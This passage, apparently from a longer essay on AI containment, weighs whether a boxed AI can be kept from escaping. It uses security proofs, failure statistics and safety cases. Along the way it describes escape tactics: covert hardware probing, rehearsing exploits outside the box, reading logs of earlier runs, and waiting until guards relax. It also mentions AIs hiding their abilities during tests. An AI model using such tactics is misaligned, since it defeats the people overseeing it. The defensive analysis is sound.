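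The value of d depends on the kind of trial. Guards can read every message the AI sends them, but a program that times its own memory accesses appears to be doing ordinary work. Such trials can also be very quick. Bird and Layzell's equipment needed about eight milliseconds to set up and measure a circuit, and at that rate 250,000 trials take little more than half an hour. An AI could therefore learn a lot about the computer it runs on before doing anything the guards would recognise as an attempt. Defenders can slow this down by denying the AI an accurate clock and any control over its own hardware.

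Guards who notice something also have to respond correctly. If they blame a faulty meter, the AI gets another try. If they restart the AI without its memory, it should have to start over, unless it can read the records of earlier runs. In ARIA's first tests, agents that could see old logs sometimes searched them for answers. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another and restricted the agents' memory, and guards who restart a boxed AI would have to do the same.

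### Practising somewhere else

An AI may not need to practise inside the box if it can practise elsewhere. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so an AI that has already broken into one version of Linux will probably succeed on its first attempt against a box running the same version in the same configuration. It could also learn of the flaw from its training data, if another AI found it and somebody published it. If it knows the guards' software well enough to run a copy in its own memory, it can rehearse inside the box without the guards seeing it fail.

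Skill with physical effects carries over less well. When Thompson moved his 50 circuits to another part of the same chip, the best one lost about 7% of its score. But another was almost perfect there, and 100 more rounds, or about seven hours of trials, restored perfect performance. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. An attacker that has practised on the same type of hardware would therefore need some trials on the individual machine, though far fewer than one starting from nothing.

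Defenders could build the box from unfamiliar parts that the AI has never been able to practise on. But they would then give up parts like seL4, which outside experts have searched for flaws for years, and an untested part probably has more ways to escape. As a compromise, they could publish the design but choose some details at random for each box, such as where programs sit in memory. Experts could still examine the design, but the AI would have to guess the details, and a wrong guess may crash the program and alert the guards.

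## Is a certificate the right standard?

Randomising the details of a box makes an escape less likely but doesn't prove that the AI can't escape. Engineers don't prove that bridges, aircraft or banks can't fail either, and people still rely on them. So optimists and sceptics also disagree about whether the lack of a certificate should stop anyone from using a boxed AI.

### What no observation can show

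Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that a computer system is secure, although a successful attack can show that it is insecure. Being secure means that nothing bad will ever happen, and nobody can observe the whole future. A system with no known flaws may still have some that nobody has found.

It is tempting to conclude that all claims about security are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. Herley's result is narrower. Let X be some protective measure:

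- "X is sufficient" means that every system with X is secure. One successful attack on a system with X refutes this.
- "X is necessary" means that every secure system has X. To refute this, somebody would have to point to a secure system without X, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure.

Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since somebody may guess the password tomorrow.

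The sceptic's claim that no box is safe without a certificate is unfalsifiable, because even a century in which every uncertified box held would not refute it. By Herley's standard, the optimist's claim that a particular box will hold is better, because an escape would refute it. But an unfalsifiable claim can still be true, and the escape that refutes the optimist may be the disaster the box was meant to prevent.

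Herley's main objection to claims of necessity is practical. Each newly imagined attack is a reason to add a protective measure, but no evidence is ever a reason to remove one. For example, people are told to use a different strong password for every account. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, they would have to memorise 4,525 bits, including which password goes with which account. That is as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Similarly, Alice added a restriction to her provability oracle after each of Bob's objections, until he considered the oracle useless.

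Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, defenders could predict that a receiver outside the box will pick up a thousand times less signal from a transmitter inside than it would without the shielding. That prediction is easy to test, unlike the claim that shielding makes the box safer, and it lets defenders compare shielding with other ways of spending the money.

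### Secure "up to modeling assumptions"

A proof can cover future attacks as well as past ones, but only those its model allows. A 2017 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation stated that formal methods can prove a computer system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, object that experts take this to mean the system withstands an attacker with the powers described in the model, while other people take it to mean the system withstands everything. In February 2018, they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned the verified kernel seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable", although its developers carefully explain that their proofs do not guarantee this. Even an expert, Benjamin Pierce, needed about a week to understand the statement of seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

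They also point out that an attack on the real system can't refute a sound proof. The Rowhammer attack changes a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours, whereas proofs about software usually assume that only a write to a cell can change it. Those proofs remain valid, but they no longer give the same reason to trust the machine. Claiming that a real machine will withstand attack therefore requires observations as well as a proof.

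Murray and van Oorschot remark that nobody describes a bridge as "proved" safe, although civil engineers use plenty of mathematics. They are right about the language, but bridges are a poor guide to the standard a box should meet because, unlike a river, an attacker looks for the weakest point. The two still value proofs, partly because a proof lets people concentrate their doubts on its assumptions.

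### What a clean record is worth

Statistics can limit a failure rate even if nothing has failed yet. Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is (1−p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about

3/n

Suppose 1,000 outside experts each try once to get a message out of a box, and all of them fail. The upper bound on such an expert's chance of success is then 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts of the same kind would still produce 30 escapes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the defenders would need three million failed attempts.

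Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how far such evidence falls short of what some industries ask for. The best-known requirement is for airliners, which should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

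t₀/(t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. Even odds of a billion hours require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Better mathematics can't help, because the problem is a lack of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating such reliability by testing is also recognised in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment.

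A good record with earlier products helps less than people might expect. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, an observer with no other information should give it an (n+1)/(n+2) chance of working next time. After ten boxes that held, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%.

Regulators certify airliners anyway. Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, explains why this can be reasonable. Let q be the chance that an aircraft's software has no serious faults, and p the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The chance that it survives n flights is

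q + (1−q)(1−p)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink, however many flights there are. If close scrutiny of the design and code justifies a q of 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of running for the whole life of the fleet without a critical failure. Flight experience provides the rest of the confidence. A new model starts with few aircraft, so regulators at first need confidence for only a few months. Each period without a failure then supports a prediction about a longer one. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says the longer period can be about ten times as long if regulators began 95% sure that there were no critical faults. If something goes wrong, regulators can ground the fleet until the problem is fixed.

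This method has failed too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. But the method shows that people can reasonably trust a system that nobody could test for long enough, if they have good reason to think it has no serious faults. For a box, q would be the chance that there is no usable exit.

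### How likely is a new kind of flaw?

Defenders may also want to know how often they should still expect a surprise. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this from their work on wartime codes. Suppose people have made n discoveries, and N₁ of them are the only one of their kind so far. The chance that the next discovery is of a new kind is then about

N₁/n

Suppose testers have found 200 flaws in a box, and ten of them are the only ones of their kind. The estimated chance that the next flaw will be of a new kind is 10/200, or 5%. If one of the 200 flaws were picked at random and treated as not yet found, it would be of a new kind only if it were one of those ten. The next flaw should be about as likely to be of a new kind.

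The estimate depends on how people sort the flaws. If they use broad categories, such as "memory error", every category may contain more than one flaw, which makes the estimate zero. The same caution applies to the reports from Mozilla and curl that AI was finding no new kinds of flaw in 2026, because a new way to combine familiar errors may still surprise the people guarding a box. The estimate also covers only the next flaw that the same search would find. The searches of curl showed that a record compiled with one tool is a poor guide to what the next tool will find.

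### An attacker that chooses its moment

The 3/n bound, Littlewood and Strigini's formula and the Good–Turing estimate assume that the trials are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. The 1,000 experts might already break the independence assumption. If they all use the same AI tool, as many of the people reporting flaws in curl did, their attempts may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

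An attacker also chooses what to try. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly affects ordinary users, and ordinary testing will almost never reveal it, but an attacker who knows what triggers it can cause the error right away.

The attacker's choice of when to act makes the statistics even less reliable. Suppose the defenders start out 95% sure that their box has no usable exit, then run it for 1,000 sessions in which nothing happens. If an exit would let something out by accident in 1% of sessions, the chance of 1,000 quiet ones would be about 0.004%, and the defenders could lower their estimate that an exit exists from 5% to about one in 440,000. But suppose an AI that knew of an exit would wait until session 1,001, when the guards have relaxed or it has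 something more valuable to send. The first 1,000 sessions would then be quiet whether or not there was an exit, so the estimate should stay at 5%.

Good's measure of the weight of evidence makes the same point in general. If E is the evidence and C the claim, the weight is

log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

Every session would be quiet if there were no exit, but also if the AI were waiting. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so quiet sessions are not evidence for either explanation over the other, however many there are.

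This is the extreme case, since an AI might not know of an exit or might fail to hide its attempts. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers it a good enough approximation to assume that a powerful AI with harmful aims will hide them until it is confident of winning. Defenders can get better evidence from people or other AIs who are paid to escape as soon as possible and so have no reason to wait. These tests show only what the testers can do, though, and the AI in the box may be more capable.

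### Arguments that answer objections

Since neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, engineers in several industries combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a demanding test for such arguments, called indefeasibility. The people making the case must have dealt with every doubt they know of and be sure that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

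Rushby illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A woman looks at a clock that reads two and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She should have checked whether it was running. Defenders who trust a box because it has shown no sign of trouble for a year may also be right by luck.

In the maintenance cable example, the defenders had a separate argument for each of the computer's three known outputs but assumed there were no others. Bloomfield and Rushby would require them to state this assumption, the coverage condition, as a separate claim, which they call a side-claim, and to support it with evidence. The evidence might be a report on who searched the building, what method they used, and how often that method had missed something elsewhere.

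Rushby argues that this turns a gap of unknown size into evidence that people can weigh. It is better than leaving the assumption unstated, and it gives defenders a reasoned way to estimate c in the formula for the box. But the strength of the evidence depends on the method's record, and no method has a record of finding the exits that a superhuman AI would find.

If developers can't yet show that their list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim about "other doubts" to remind everybody that something may be missing. This claim resembles the virtual move in Halpern and Rêgo's games. They also suggest asking a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, which takes only one strong objection.

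A finished case may keep some objections as residual doubts if people have examined them and judged the risk small. For example, an automatic checker may leave a few questions for human reviewers, who sometimes make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not be. An unknown doubt is different because nobody has judged how serious it is. A case isn't indefeasible if there may be doubts its authors don't know about, so nobody can fully meet the standard in a rich domain.

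Rushby acknowledges that indefeasibility suits systems and surroundings that people can predict, and he thinks it breaks down for self-driving cars, which learn from data and share the road with unpredictable drivers. One alternative is to learn from crashes, and another is to add monitors and backup systems. He would still keep indefeasibility as a goal because it makes people try to think of everything.

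Expressing confidence in the whole argument as a number hasn't worked well. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby published simple methods in 2024 but later stopped recommending them for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they offer a new method that avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they still rely mainly on logic and challenge.

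### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to the risk that people misuse an AI for cyberattacks. Its example includes the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. One objection to this claim was left unresolved, and the paper assumes for the sake of the exercise that the remaining doubt is minor because attacks would be detected late rather than missed. A real case would have to justify that assumption, and it would be as hard to cover every novel attack as to cover every exit from a box.

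Barrett and colleagues imagined a company whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 models couldn't scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims of their own. Barrett's team tried to build on that case for the imaginary company, but they found serious objections they couldn't answer.

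The team then changed the question by limiting the agent to product development, adding controls around it, and asking whether to pay for more controls and evidence instead of whether to deploy. The case, which had been impossible to make, became feasible. The team also compared its argument with official guidance on human employees who betray their employers, and found two dangers it had left out: the AI might influence the staff, or it might give another attacker access to the company's systems. The comparison added to the list of dangers but didn't show that the list was complete.

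Barrett and colleagues also sketched a reverse safety case, arguing for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that building superintelligence with current methods would cause a catastrophe. They suspect that nobody could dismiss all the significant objections to that argument either. If so, sceptics can't meet the standard of indefeasibility for their prediction, just as optimists can't meet it for a box.

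### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, much depends on which side has to. The sceptics' best reason for placing the burden on the defenders is that an escape might be impossible to undo. Let B be the benefit of using the box, L the loss if the AI escapes, and p the chance of escape. Using the box is worthwhile on average only if

p < B/(B + L)

The probability of the loss, p, must be below one in a thousand if the loss would be 999 times the benefit, and below about one in a million if it would be a million times the benefit. When the loss is large enough, defenders therefore need near-certainty, but not a certificate. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting, since defenders who leave the AI switched off today can switch it on next year. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims about security should improve through counterexamples, as scientific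 theories do. For a box, those counterexamples have to come from tests, because defenders might not get the chance to learn from a real escape.

The formula also shows the problem with treating the loss as infinite. Every option with any chance of that loss becomes unacceptable. That rules out running the boxed AI if it has any chance of escaping, but it could also rule out leaving it switched off, if its work would have helped people defend themselves against unconfined AIs.

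A standard that nothing can meet doesn't help people choose between options. An AI that can output only one bit from a shielded room and an AI with an open internet connection both lack a certificate, yet the first is obviously safer. Herley makes the same criticism of security advice in general, arguing that if every measure is "necessary", people with limited time and money have no systematic way to decide which to adopt first.

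People may also work around an impossible standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe how the aviation industry did this with its one-in-a-billion requirement. In its software guidelines, the industry accepted that nobody could demonstrate such a figure and recommended good practice instead. Elsewhere, requirements have become stricter faster than the ability to demonstrate them has improved. In about 1990, the protection system of a British nuclear reactor had to have a failure probability of no more than one in ten million per demand. For a design proposed some 20 years later, the limit was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: use the system with limited confidence, don't use it, or openly set a lower requirement and let society decide whether the risk is acceptable.

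An older British rule for nuclear plants is a more workable standard. Littlewood and Strigini report that designers could never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If they needed more safety than that, they had to add separate protection. Defenders of a box could likewise limit how much they trust any single barrier. But they couldn't simply multiply the failure rates of two barriers to get the chance that both fail, because experiments show that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

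People who want to switch the AI on should have to show near-certainty that it is safe, because an escape could be irreversible. But they only need to show that p is low enough, which they might do by limiting (1−c)·h without proving that every exit is closed. If they can't, they can do as Barrett's team did and add controls and gather more evidence before deciding. Barrett and colleagues worry that this could go on indefinitely, because an AI might hide its abilities during every test, or people might never imagine the way it will fail. Somebody would then have to decide without knowing whether the AI was safe.
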